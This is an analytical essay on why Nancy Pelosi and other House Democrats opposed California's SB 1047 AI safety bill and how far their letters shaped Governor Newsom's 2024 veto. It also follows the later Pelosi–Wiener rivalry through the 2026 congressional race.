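Pelosi did not discuss any of the bill's provisions. Her one specific prediction, that it would stifle innovation and harm the American AI "ecosystem", came from Fei-Fei Li, in a passage that The Voice of San Francisco quoted. She described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". The state's leading AI scientists disagreed about the bill, though a reader might have concluded from this description that they opposed it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, had signed a letter supporting it.

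She ended by saying she wanted California to help "small entrepreneurs and academia – not Big Tech – to dominate", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). This was an odd reason to oppose SB 1047, because its main duties applied only to the largest developers, and Google and Meta were fighting it. Pelosi did not mention CalCompute, which was meant to help academics and which Lofgren had praised.

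Pelosi's reasoning makes more sense as a version of the argument about open-weight models, though she did not make that argument explicitly. Li had made it in her article, and Lofgren and Eshoo put it to Rivas three days after Pelosi's statement.

In a reply that The Voice of San Francisco also quoted, Wiener called the bill "light-touch" and repeated that every large AI company had already promised to do the tests it required. Pelosi had not said which part of the bill she objected to, so he had little room to be more specific.

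### Whether it was a first

In The American Prospect, Lovely wrote that Pelosi's statement "appears to be her first opposition" to a fellow Democrat's state legislation in her decades in Congress. He did not say how he had checked. Pelosi entered the House in 1987, so a proper check would have to cover 37 years of press releases, letters and interviews, many from before politicians had websites. The claim, which concerns only what she said in public, is plausible because national leaders rarely gain anything by attacking their own party's state legislators, but nobody has established it.

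Pelosi had taken sides on state bills before. In September 2018 she appeared at a press conference in San Francisco for SB 822, Wiener's bill to require internet providers to treat all websites equally. The legislature had passed it, and Governor Jerry Brown had not yet decided whether to sign. According to her office's *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (2018), she thanked Wiener for his "great leadership" and said it was a joy to see a relatively new state senator take up the cause.

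The 2018 event makes the 2024 statement look a little less extraordinary, since Pelosi was already willing to use her name to influence a governor's decision on a state technology bill. It also shows that she did not think such rules always had to be federal. But in 2018 the Trump administration had just repealed the federal rules on the subject (Mission Local, 2026). In 2024 she could at least point to a Democratic president who was working on AI.

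Her praise in 2018 also suggests that she and Wiener were on good terms then, so if she turned against him for personal reasons, she did so later.

### The succession explanation

In August 2024, Politico was the first to report a possible personal motive for Pelosi's statement. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of that report, Wiener had been interested in Pelosi's seat and could end up running against her daughter, Christine Pelosi. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* likewise said he was expected to run once Pelosi retired, possibly against her daughter. He was an obvious candidate because his state Senate district covered almost the same area as her House district.

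On this theory, Pelosi opposed SB 1047 to keep Wiener from winning a national reputation that he could use against Christine. After the veto, the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote that "insiders" believed Pelosi was waging a "shadow campaign" against Wiener. The post relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, who had just lost and had reason to be angry with her. Its author did not fully endorse the idea, presenting it as the most conspiratorial of several possible explanations.

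Pelosi rejected the theory on KQED's radio program Forum on 29 August 2024. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said of Politico, according to KQED. She said she did not want California "going down a bad path on something this serious" and that her opposition had nothing to do with elections. Her denial is weak evidence against the theory, because she would have said much the same if it were true.

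The theory was right that Wiener wanted the seat, which Politico reported more than a year before he declared. Its assumption that Pelosi saw the AI bill as important to the succession is weaker. She was running for re-election that November, so the seat would probably not be open until January 2027, and Christine had not said she would run. Wiener was best known for his work on housing, and few San Franciscans in 2024 were likely to choose a representative based on his views on AI safety.

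The timing gives little support to the theory that Pelosi wanted to damage Wiener. He introduced the bill in February 2024, and she said nothing publicly about it until the day after eight colleagues had written to Newsom. If that was her aim, she could have spoken sooner, though she might have waited to see whether the bill would fail without her.

KQED reported that London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and Wiener's longtime ally, also criticized the bill in an open letter, saying that it needed more work and might add unnecessary bureaucracy. Breed was seeking re-election as mayor, not a seat in Congress. She may have had other political reasons, but her letter suggests that not every San Francisco Democrat who opposed SB 1047 was Wiener's rival.

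The theory cannot explain why the other eight members opposed the bill. None of them represented San Francisco or had a relative who might run there. Lofgren wrote to Wiener nine days before Pelosi's statement, and Lovely reported that Lofgren organized the letter to Newsom. The eight members' letters would fit the theory only if Pelosi had recruited them, and nobody has produced evidence that she did.

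Eight colleagues took Pelosi's position on the bill without a daughter in the race for her seat, so her opinion needs no special explanation, but her decision to announce it does. She could have signed the joint letter or spoken privately with Newsom, whose aunt had married her brother-in-law, according to The Dispatch. Instead she issued a statement under her own name against a legislator from her own city. Either rivalry or a belief that the opposition needed a more famous name than Lofgren's would explain that choice.

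### Colleagues, shares and donors

Pelosi may have agreed with Lofgren. She had led the House Democrats for twenty years, a job that depends on trusting committee leaders about subjects one has no time to study. This would explain why her statement contained so little argument and why it came right after the eight-member letter. A politician who wanted to hurt Wiener would also have quoted the most respectable critics she could find, so another motive remains possible. But agreement with Lofgren requires fewer assumptions about Pelosi's state of mind than the succession theory does.

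Lovely drew attention to the Pelosi family's investments. Nancy Pelosi's financial disclosure for 2023 showed that her household owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The range is wide because House members report asset values in broad bands. In June and July 2024 her husband, Paul Pelosi, bought 20,000 Nvidia shares for an estimated $2.4 million, and in July he sold 5,000 Microsoft shares for about $2.1 million.

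Pelosi had a conflict of interest because her household had millions of dollars invested in Big Tech, which the bill could have affected. Google could expect to develop covered models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out computing power, so the bill's rules for large computing clusters could have applied to them. Pelosi said in her statement that she did not want Big Tech to dominate, but she did not mention her household's investments.

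It is less clear that SB 1047 threatened the value of those shares. If Google had spent $1 billion on the computing power for one model and then received the largest fine for a first violation, it would have owed $100 million. That was 0.005 percent of the value of Google's parent company, which was worth about $2 trillion at the time. If the Pelosis had held the full $80 million in Google alone, their share of the loss would have been $4,000.

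The bill could have had costs beyond the fines. The attorney general could have sued for damages after a catastrophe, and investors might have worried that the bill would slow the whole industry or inspire stricter laws elsewhere. These costs could have been much larger than $4,000, but they are much more speculative. Paul Pelosi's purchases suggest he was not very worried about them. He bought Nvidia after the state Senate had passed the bill, when anyone following it would have known it might become law.

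Astral Codex Ten's simplest explanation for Pelosi's statement, which it called "boring," was that she represents San Francisco and has many friends and donors who invest in technology. That is probably true of anyone who has represented the city for decades, and such ties would have made it easy for the bill's opponents to reach her. The blog did not say which opponents had spoken to her about SB 1047. It named Ron Conway, a billionaire investor who it said had apparently lobbied against the bill, but described him as a close ally and major donor of Newsom's, which is not evidence that he influenced Pelosi.

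As with the contributions to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, the donors' access to Pelosi does not show what passed between them.

### The race for her seat

Wiener announced on 22 October 2025 that he would run for Congress. Pelosi, then 85, had not said whether she would seek another term, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prominent California Senator Makes Bid for Pelosi House Seat* (2025). CalMatters (2025) reported that Wiener had previously insisted he would wait for her to step aside. His announcement confirmed what Politico had said about his ambitions. It also gave Pelosi a grievance against him that she could not have had in August 2024.

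Bloomberg Government's *Pelosi's Retirement Throws Open Race for San Francisco Seat* (2025) reported that she announced her retirement two weeks later. Her decision made possible the contest that Politico had described.

Within days of her mother's retirement announcement, Christine Pelosi said she would run for Wiener's state Senate seat rather than the House seat. SFist (2025), a local news site, raised the possibility that she was deferring to Wiener or acknowledging her lack of political experience. Her decision does not refute the succession theory, which depends on what her mother expected in 2024. Wiener gave some support to the idea that Christine had been a serious possibility. In an account carried by KEYT, he acknowledged that his relationship with Nancy Pelosi had become "a little bit strained" as he made clear that he would enter the race before she had announced her retirement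 and would not step aside for her daughter.

In May 2026 Pelosi endorsed Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. California's primary sends the top two candidates to the general election, regardless of party. Wiener already led by double digits, so Chan first had to finish ahead of Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy former technology worker who was funding his own campaign. Miller (2026) wrote in *Nancy Pelosi puts thumb on the scale in race for her successor* that the endorsement could push Chan into second place. At that stage, the endorsement threatened Chakrabarti at least as much as Wiener.

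Chan finished second in the primary on 2 June, with 29.7 percent to Wiener's 40.7, according to the Washington Examiner's *In Pelosi's district, a battle over the future of San Francisco Democrats*. After that, Pelosi plainly worked against Wiener. In August she attacked his campaign over a parody chatbot that mocked Chan, calling the chatbot sexist and racist. Wiener complained that "Nancy has basically taken over Connie's campaign", according to a commentary from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford.

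Chan conceded on 4 November, the day after the election. Wiener was ahead by 55.5 percent to 44.5 with an estimated 57 percent of the votes counted (Lopez 2026, *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*). His victory shows that Pelosi's opposition was not enough to stop him in 2026, but not whether she had tried to stop him two years earlier.

### Reading the feud backwards

Pelosi opposed Wiener's bill and later opposed Wiener himself in the 2026 campaign. This may suggest that she had been opposing him all along, but it does not prove that Politico was right.

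Wiener's early entry into the race is enough to explain his later feud with Pelosi. Nevius, a San Francisco columnist, wrote that nobody seriously disputed the conventional view that Wiener had annoyed her by declaring his candidacy before she announced her retirement, after promising to wait. Wiener declared fourteen months after her statement on SB 1047. Even if her objections to the bill were entirely sincere, she would still have had this reason to endorse someone else in 2026. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence for the succession theory, since it would be almost as likely if the theory were false.

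The Hoover Institution commentary gave similar reasons for Pelosi's opposition to Wiener. It mentioned that he had announced early, that he was not a relative, and that she reportedly wanted a woman to hold the seat, but it did not mention SB 1047. Cause and effect could also run the other way, with the dispute over the bill helping to sour a relationship that had begun well.

The feud supports the theory in one respect. Nevius thought that Pelosi might have delayed her announcement because she hoped to pass the seat to her daughter Christine, and that Wiener's candidacy got in the way. If Pelosi had that hope in 2025, she may well have had it in 2024. But she could have wanted Christine to succeed her and also thought that the AI bill was badly written. A message from August 2024 in which Pelosi or her staff discussed the bill's effect on Wiener's prospects would be much better evidence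 than anything from the campaign, but no such message is public.

### SB 1047 in the campaign

SB 1047 came up in the race mostly as part of Wiener's biography. His technology platform, which Mission Local described in May 2026, proposed taking his state AI rules national. The article presented SB 1047 as his first attempt at such rules and SB 53 as the one that succeeded. He also wanted outside organizations to check that developers met minimum safety standards, and courts to be able to halt a model's development if a company treated fines as a cost of doing business. SB 1047, which Pelosi had called ill-informed, had similar provisions requiring yearly outside audits and letting the attorney general seek court orders.

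No leading candidate ran on Pelosi's 2024 position. Chakrabarti wanted a federal agency to license AI companies before they trained their models. SB 1047 would not have required such licenses. New India Abroad reported that he also accused Wiener of watering down AI regulation after meeting industry lobbyists. That charge could apply to the August 2024 amendments as well as to SB 53. Wiener's opponents had called him reckless for regulating AI companies, and two years later he had to defend himself against the claim that he had been too lenient with them.

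Chan, the candidate Pelosi chose, was more skeptical of AI than Wiener and thought it might be a bubble. But she also wanted to regulate it, and her priorities were safety and protecting jobs. Pho (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* that by September voters were asking about AI often enough that canvassers had to learn how to answer them. Chan would have been a strange choice if Pelosi had still cared mainly about stopping laws like SB 1047, although Wiener was the candidate most likely to write another one.

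Wiener's AI bills also helped him raise money. His campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Opponents criticized the money, and Wiener replied that he had earned the group's support by getting AI rules passed before any other American legislator. If Pelosi hoped in 2024 that defeating SB 1047 would deprive him of a useful issue, she was wrong.

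Wiener will take Pelosi's House seat in January 2027. He has said he wants federal law to require testing, audits and a kill switch for AI models, and that he opposes broad preemption of state laws. He also wants a powerful federal AI regulator and has pointed to legislation proposed by Ro Khanna as a model.

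## How much the intervention mattered to Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as Pelosi and her colleagues wanted, a little over six weeks after eight of them asked him to. People who followed the fight closely have disagreed about how much the members influenced his decision.

Some commentators thought the congressional Democrats' intervention was decisive. Lovely wrote in The Guardian that the bill's "death knell" probably came from Pelosi, though this claim concerns only her statement, not Lofgren's letters. Transformer wrote in an editorial that "Democratic elites torpedoed" the bill, but it also blamed donors, a lobbyist and Newsom's presidential ambitions.

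Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* suggests that the intervention played a smaller role, describing the bill's opponents, including House Democrats, as having found "a willing partner in Newsom". On this reading, he already favored a veto and the members gave him political cover. A Democratic governor who rejects a bill that most Democratic legislators voted for looks less isolated if a former Speaker of the House has also criticized it.

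The letters may also have been redundant. Few people have said so outright, but Astral Codex Ten's explanation of the veto gives the members of Congress little role. The blog listed the investor Ron Conway first among the people to whom Newsom plausibly owed favors. It said something similar probably applied to Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, two other wealthy technology investors. It treated Pelosi's opposition as a surprise and did not attribute the veto to her.

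The main disagreement is about how likely a veto already was before mid-August. Evidence about Newsom therefore matters more than evidence about the members of Congress.

### Lofgren's approaches to state legislators

Lofgren also tried to stop the bill before it reached Newsom. According to Politico, ahead of a key vote she personally urged other lawmakers to reject it. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas had an extra reason to listen to her because his district overlaps with hers, but he voted for the bill.

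Lofgren may have persuaded some state legislators. Seven Assembly Democrats voted no, and no vote was recorded for 16 of the 80 seats. In *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, an online discussion among forecasters, one participant called abstaining "a polite way to vote No". Opposition also grew in the state Senate between May and August. But companies and trade groups were lobbying the same legislators, and nobody has named a legislator who changed sides because of Lofgren.

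Even if she did lose the bill some votes, this would hardly have affected the outcome, because the legislature was very unlikely to override a veto.

Opposition from prominent House Democrats did not stop the legislature from passing the bill, but the votes are weaker evidence of how much it influenced Newsom. Each Assembly member shared responsibility for the vote with dozens of colleagues, while Newsom had to decide alone and had more reason to care about national politics. One of the forecasters thought that Newsom wanted to be president, and that state legislators had probably just been annoyed with Pelosi for "butting into state business".

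### What Newsom had said and done before August

At an event in San Francisco on 29 May, ten weeks before Lofgren's first letter, Newsom said that California could put itself in a "perilous position" if it over-regulated AI or chased "the shiny object". In the Politico report *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI*, White (2024) interpreted this as a signal to the Democratic legislators advancing dozens of AI bills. Newsom also said he did not want to cede the field to other states or countries. Jason Elliott, his deputy chief of staff, argued that staying in first place meant working with the companies based in California.

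The members therefore did not need to teach Newsom the economic argument, but he had not publicly taken a position on SB 1047. According to White, he deflected a question about the bill and said that when a technology's inventors ask for regulation, "that's a different environment".

His record on other technology bills also suggests a veto was likely. In 2023 he vetoed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a human operator in any self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The union tried again in 2024, and he announced his second veto the day before he vetoed SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. Both times he turned down a powerful Democratic constituency for the sake of innovation, and nobody has suggested that members of Congress persuaded him to do so.

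But he did not always side with the industry. In 2024 he signed a bill limiting addictive social media feeds for children, despite opposition from Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. NetChoice also sued to block a children's privacy law he had signed in 2022, and the Los Angeles Times reported that he complained about the suit directly to technology executives. Those laws protected children from products already on the market. SB 1047 was more like the truck bills because it put duties on companies still developing a technology in which Newsom wanted California to lead.

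KQED's *California Blinks* reported that, according to Wiener, the governor's office had not engaged with his while the bill was going through the legislature. If Newsom had hoped to sign the bill, he would have had good reason to ask for changes while legislators could still make them. Newsom's silence is weak evidence that a veto was coming, because he may have been putting off the decision. He did offer amendments to the second truck bill, and he vetoed it when its supporters did not accept them.

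### The remarks at Dreamforce

On 17 September, with the bill on his desk, Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, alongside its chief executive, Marc Benioff, who is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Newsom worried that the bill would have a "chilling effect", "particularly in the open source community" (Fortune, 2024), and said of AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he was also weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He described some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature as "more surgical".

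These remarks are closer to the letters than anything White reported him saying in May. Lofgren's letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, had criticized the bill for "focusing on hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable risks". The eight members drew the same contrast in their letter to Newsom, and they too emphasized open-source software. Newsom seems to have picked up two of their main objections at some point that summer.

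Newsom could have picked up these objections elsewhere. Fei-Fei Li had made the open-source argument in Fortune before any of the members wrote, and trade groups quoted the eight-member letter to him on 27 August, repeating its arguments. His Dreamforce remarks show that he found the objections worth repeating in public, but not that he learned them from Lofgren.

Newsom presented himself as undecided. He told the conference that he had just heard two leaders in the field argue opposite sides of the bill backstage. The Los Angeles Times quoted him as saying that the decision on this sort of bill depended on "who the last person on the call was". If he meant this, the members had not settled the matter in August, though one of them could still have swayed him later. But a governor has good reasons to sound undecided while both sides are lobbying him, and everything he said about the merits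 that day pointed toward a veto.

### The veto message and the letters

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the members on some points and contradicted them on others.

| Subject | The members | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis" | Rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science" |
| California's economy | Technology drives the state's prosperity, and companies might leave | The state has 32 of the 50 leading AI companies; no prediction that they would leave |
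| Present harms | The bill neglected them | He had signed other bills to deal with them |
| Open-weight models | Developers would stop releasing them | Not mentioned |
| The "kill switch" | It would drive entrepreneurs away | Not mentioned |
| Small developers | The bill would hurt them | Small models may be as dangerous as large ones, or more so |
| How people use a model | Legislators should target real-world harm | The bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings |
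| State or federal rules | California should defer to Congress | California may act alone, especially if Congress does not act |

Newsom's most important agreement with the congressional Democrats was about evidence. He refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Lofgren and Eshoo had objected to "such a restrictive law" on similar grounds in a letter copied to him.

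Lofgren wrote on 7 August that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same phrase to describe the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. The eight members reused at least the end of Lofgren's sentence in their letter to him, so his staff had probably seen the phrase there.

The phrase is ordinary official language, but eight words in the same order are unlikely to be a coincidence. However, in the same sentence, Newsom called the institute's parent agency the "National Institute of Science and Technology", while Lofgren had used the correct name, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Whoever drafted Newsom's sentence may have remembered a phrase from the letters, but was not copying from them carefully.

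Two other similarities are weaker evidence that the intervention influenced Newsom. Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy, while Newsom said this about AI itself. Pelosi and Newsom both called the bill well-intentioned, but politicians usually say that about a colleague's bill before opposing it.

Newsom's omissions are more surprising. Twelve days earlier he had singled out open-source developers, but he did not mention them in his veto message. He also left out the shutdown requirement, liability for other people's modifications, and companies leaving the state. Together these subjects make up about half of the argument in Lofgren's first letter.

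Newsom argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Lofgren and Eshoo had come close to this argument when they asked legislators to find ways for small firms to meet the same requirements as large ones, but they were worried about competition rather than danger. Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whatever people used it for.

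Pelosi's reaction suggests that she did not help work out Newsom's reasons for the veto. According to Politico, she praised the veto less than an hour after he issued it. She presented it as a win for small entrepreneurs and academics, although he had just criticized the bill for not regulating small models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* collects reactions from people who noticed the mismatch. One of them, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, remarked that California's Democrats were not trying particularly hard to coordinate.

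Newsom disagreed with Lofgren and Eshoo's view that California should defer to Congress. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, though he may have had OpenAI in mind, since it had also made the national security argument. A California-only approach "may well be warranted", he added, "especially absent federal action by Congress". Lofgren evidently did not think he had adopted her view, since she repeated it when she commended the veto.

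Several critics thought Newsom's stated reasons were a pretext. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models. He suspected that the real causes were concern for the industry, successful lobbying or presidential ambition. He knew of only one person, the policy writer Dean Ball, who took even some of the explanation at face value. If the critics were right, the veto message shows which arguments Newsom thought would sound best, and the borrowed phrase and missing objections reveal little about what persuaded him. The passage on state action is harder to dismiss as a pretext, because he did not need it to justify a veto and it contradicted people on his side.

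### Who else could reach Newsom

Lofgren and Pelosi could reach Newsom directly as well as by letter. Roll Call published a photograph of Lofgren sitting with Newsom at the Democratic National Convention a few days after she wrote to him. State delegations sit together at conventions, so the picture shows only that she had a chance to raise the bill. Pelosi, whom Politico described as close to Newsom, could presumably call him whenever she liked. KQED reported that local members of Congress were among those who lobbied his office heavily in the month before the veto, but it did not name them or describe what they said.

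Other opponents had at least as much access to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney to press for a veto. Newsom had broken the state's COVID rules by attending Kinney's birthday dinner. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California before, also hired a lobbyist with close ties to the governor, according to The American Prospect. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other issues in the first half of 2024.

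Conway was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall, according to the Los Angeles Times. Astral Codex Ten put his gift at $200,000 and said he had also helped organize the industry against the recall. Transformer wrote that he owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. He had also supported Wiener, so his opposition to SB 1047 was probably not personal.

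Newsom also had a budgetary reason to pay attention to the technology industry, apart from its donations. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, so a bad year for technology companies can cause a large shortfall in the state budget. Kim-Mai Cutler, a San Francisco investor, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill that the industry opposed so strongly.

The eight members and Pelosi had relied on Li's article, but Li did not need them to bring her views to Newsom. In May he had moderated a public conversation between her and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, which Courthouse News covered. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that when he announced the veto, he said he was working with Li and other researchers on new safeguards.

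Newsom also faced pressure to sign the bill from Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and many Hollywood celebrities. Most Californians in polls by the bill's supporters wanted him to sign it too. Anthropic had written that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Signing it would have both helped and hurt Newsom politically.

How much the members of Congress influenced Newsom's veto depends on what he was afraid of. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that a politician considering a presidential run would be afraid of angering technology donors. If that was Newsom's main concern, Lofgren and Pelosi added little pressure, because the donors were speaking for themselves.

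Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave KQED a different explanation. He suggested that many people in Sacramento could not predict how the bill would affect the industry and may have thought a veto safer. An uncertain governor might well listen to the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for AI. Pelosi's opinion would matter most if Newsom worried about how leading national Democrats saw him.

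If Newsom wanted political cover for the veto, he made little use of the members of Congress who opposed the bill. He named none of them in his veto message, and when he announced the veto he mentioned academics instead. Still, he had little need to name Pelosi, because almost every news report about the bill already mentioned her.

### The comparison with SB 53

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's lighter bill on frontier models. None of the nine members appears to have opposed it publicly. Too much else had changed since the veto to conclude that Newsom was willing to sign because senior Democrats had stopped objecting.

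SB 53 left out the duties that had caused most of the controversy in 2024. It also followed the work of an expert group that Newsom had set up, whose leaders included Li and Chayes. Endorsing a bill based on the group's advice let him regulate AI without admitting that the veto had been a mistake.

Washington had also changed since 2024, when the members could argue that President Biden was already acting on AI. In May 2025 more than 30 state legislators from both parties wrote to the House leaders and California's congressional delegation to oppose the proposed ten-year moratorium, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). The following month the Office of the Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) presented the experts' report as part of Newsom's resistance to Trump.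 A California Democrat who publicly asked Newsom to veto an AI safety bill that summer would have helped Republicans make their case for the moratorium.

The comparison with SB 53 has another problem. The bill kept much of what Lofgren and Eshoo had praised, so the changes that made it easier for Newsom to sign also gave the members less to object to. He might have signed it even if they had objected.

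Newsom wrote in his veto message that California could act without Congress, and a year later he signed a state AI safety law, SB 53. This makes it more likely that he meant that part of the message, and less likely that he vetoed SB 1047 out of deference to Lofgren's view of federal authority.

### How likely the veto was without the letters

The members' share of responsibility depends on how likely Newsom was to veto the bill without them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a veto was 85 percent with the letters and 75 percent without them. If the same September happened 100 times, Newsom would veto the bill 85 times with the letters and 75 times without. The letters would then account for 10 of the 85 vetoes:

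(0.85 − 0.75) / 0.85 ≈ 12 percent

If the chance of a veto without the letters was only 30 percent, the letters would account for 55 of the 85 vetoes, or about 65 percent. The calculation assumes that the letters never provoked Newsom into signing a bill he would otherwise have vetoed, which seems a safe assumption.

| Chance of a veto with the letters (illustrative) | Chance without them (illustrative) | Share of the veto due to the letters |
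|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 12% |
| 85% | 50% | 41% |
| 85% | 30% | 65% |
| 54% | 45% | 17% |
| 54% | 30% | 44% |

The 54 percent in the last two rows comes from a betting market. Before Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, traders on Polymarket gave the bill a 46 percent chance of becoming law, according to Mowshowitz. The legislature had already passed it, so the other 54 percent was in effect the chance of a veto. That rose to 80 percent the same day. At some point before the decision, traders on another forecasting site, Manifold, put the chance of a veto at 77 percent in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*

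Newsom vetoes about 15 percent of the bills that reach him, so the traders knew that this one was in unusual trouble. But they had known about the letters and Pelosi's statement for a month and still gave the bill a nearly even chance. Those odds count against Lovely's claim about a death knell. They also count against the view that the veto was almost certain from the start, because the letters can hardly have made a veto less likely.

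The prices reflect what the traders knew, which may not have been much. The Polymarket question, *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*, attracted only 519 traders and about $554,000 in bets. Ball thought the prediction markets had been poor throughout and that, after the "chilling effect" remarks, the veto was obvious to anyone paying attention. One participant in the forecasters' discussion put the chance of a veto at 80 percent, partly because Pelosi's opposition to a state bill was so unusual, and another put it at 60 percent. Politico called the veto one of Newsom's least surprising moves of the year. Its reporters knew Sacramento better than most traders did, but they wrote this after the veto, when it was easy to think it had been predictable.

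Newsom would more likely than not have vetoed SB 1047 without hearing from any member of Congress, given his warnings in May, his vetoes of the truck bills and the strength of the industry's campaign. The members probably made the veto somewhat more likely. If they raised the chance from 60 to 70 percent, for example, they would account for about 14 percent of the veto. Someone who believes Pelosi's opinion mattered a lot to Newsom could reasonably think the chance rose from 40 to 70 percent, which would make the members' share about 43 percent. The public evidence so far doesn't rule out either estimate.

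The shares for different opponents also need not add up to 100 percent. Newsom might have been willing to defy either the investors or his own party's leaders, but not both. In that case, he would have signed the bill if either group had stayed out, and each could truthfully say the veto would not have happened without it.

### The records that would show it

The most useful record would be the governor's file on the bill. A governor's staff and state agencies usually write analyses that recommend signing or vetoing a bill. If Newsom's advisers were already recommending a veto in July, the intervention by members of Congress mattered little. If the advice changed in the second half of August and the new version quoted Lofgren, the intervention mattered a good deal.

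California's public records law exempts letters to and from the governor's office, so reporters could not use it to get Newsom's file on SB 1047. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his papers will then go to the State Archives. State law lets a departing governor close many of his papers for decades, but not his files on bills that reached his desk. The SB 1047 file should therefore become available long before any papers from Lofgren's or Pelosi's offices.

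The file may not cover conversations, so researchers would also need Newsom's calendars and phone records from 15 August to 29 September. These might show when he spoke to Pelosi, Lofgren, Conway and Li, and who was the last person on the call. A conversation with Pelosi shortly before Dreamforce would make Lovely's view much more plausible.

Polymarket's price history for mid-August would be easier to get. A sharp fall on 16 August, when Pelosi issued her statement, would suggest that traders thought her opposition mattered. A change on 15 August would be harder to interpret, because the Appropriations Committee approved and amended the bill the same day the eight members wrote. Drafts of the veto message would help too, if Newsom's staff kept them. They might show when he settled on the argument about small models, and whether the eight words he shared with Lofgren came from her.
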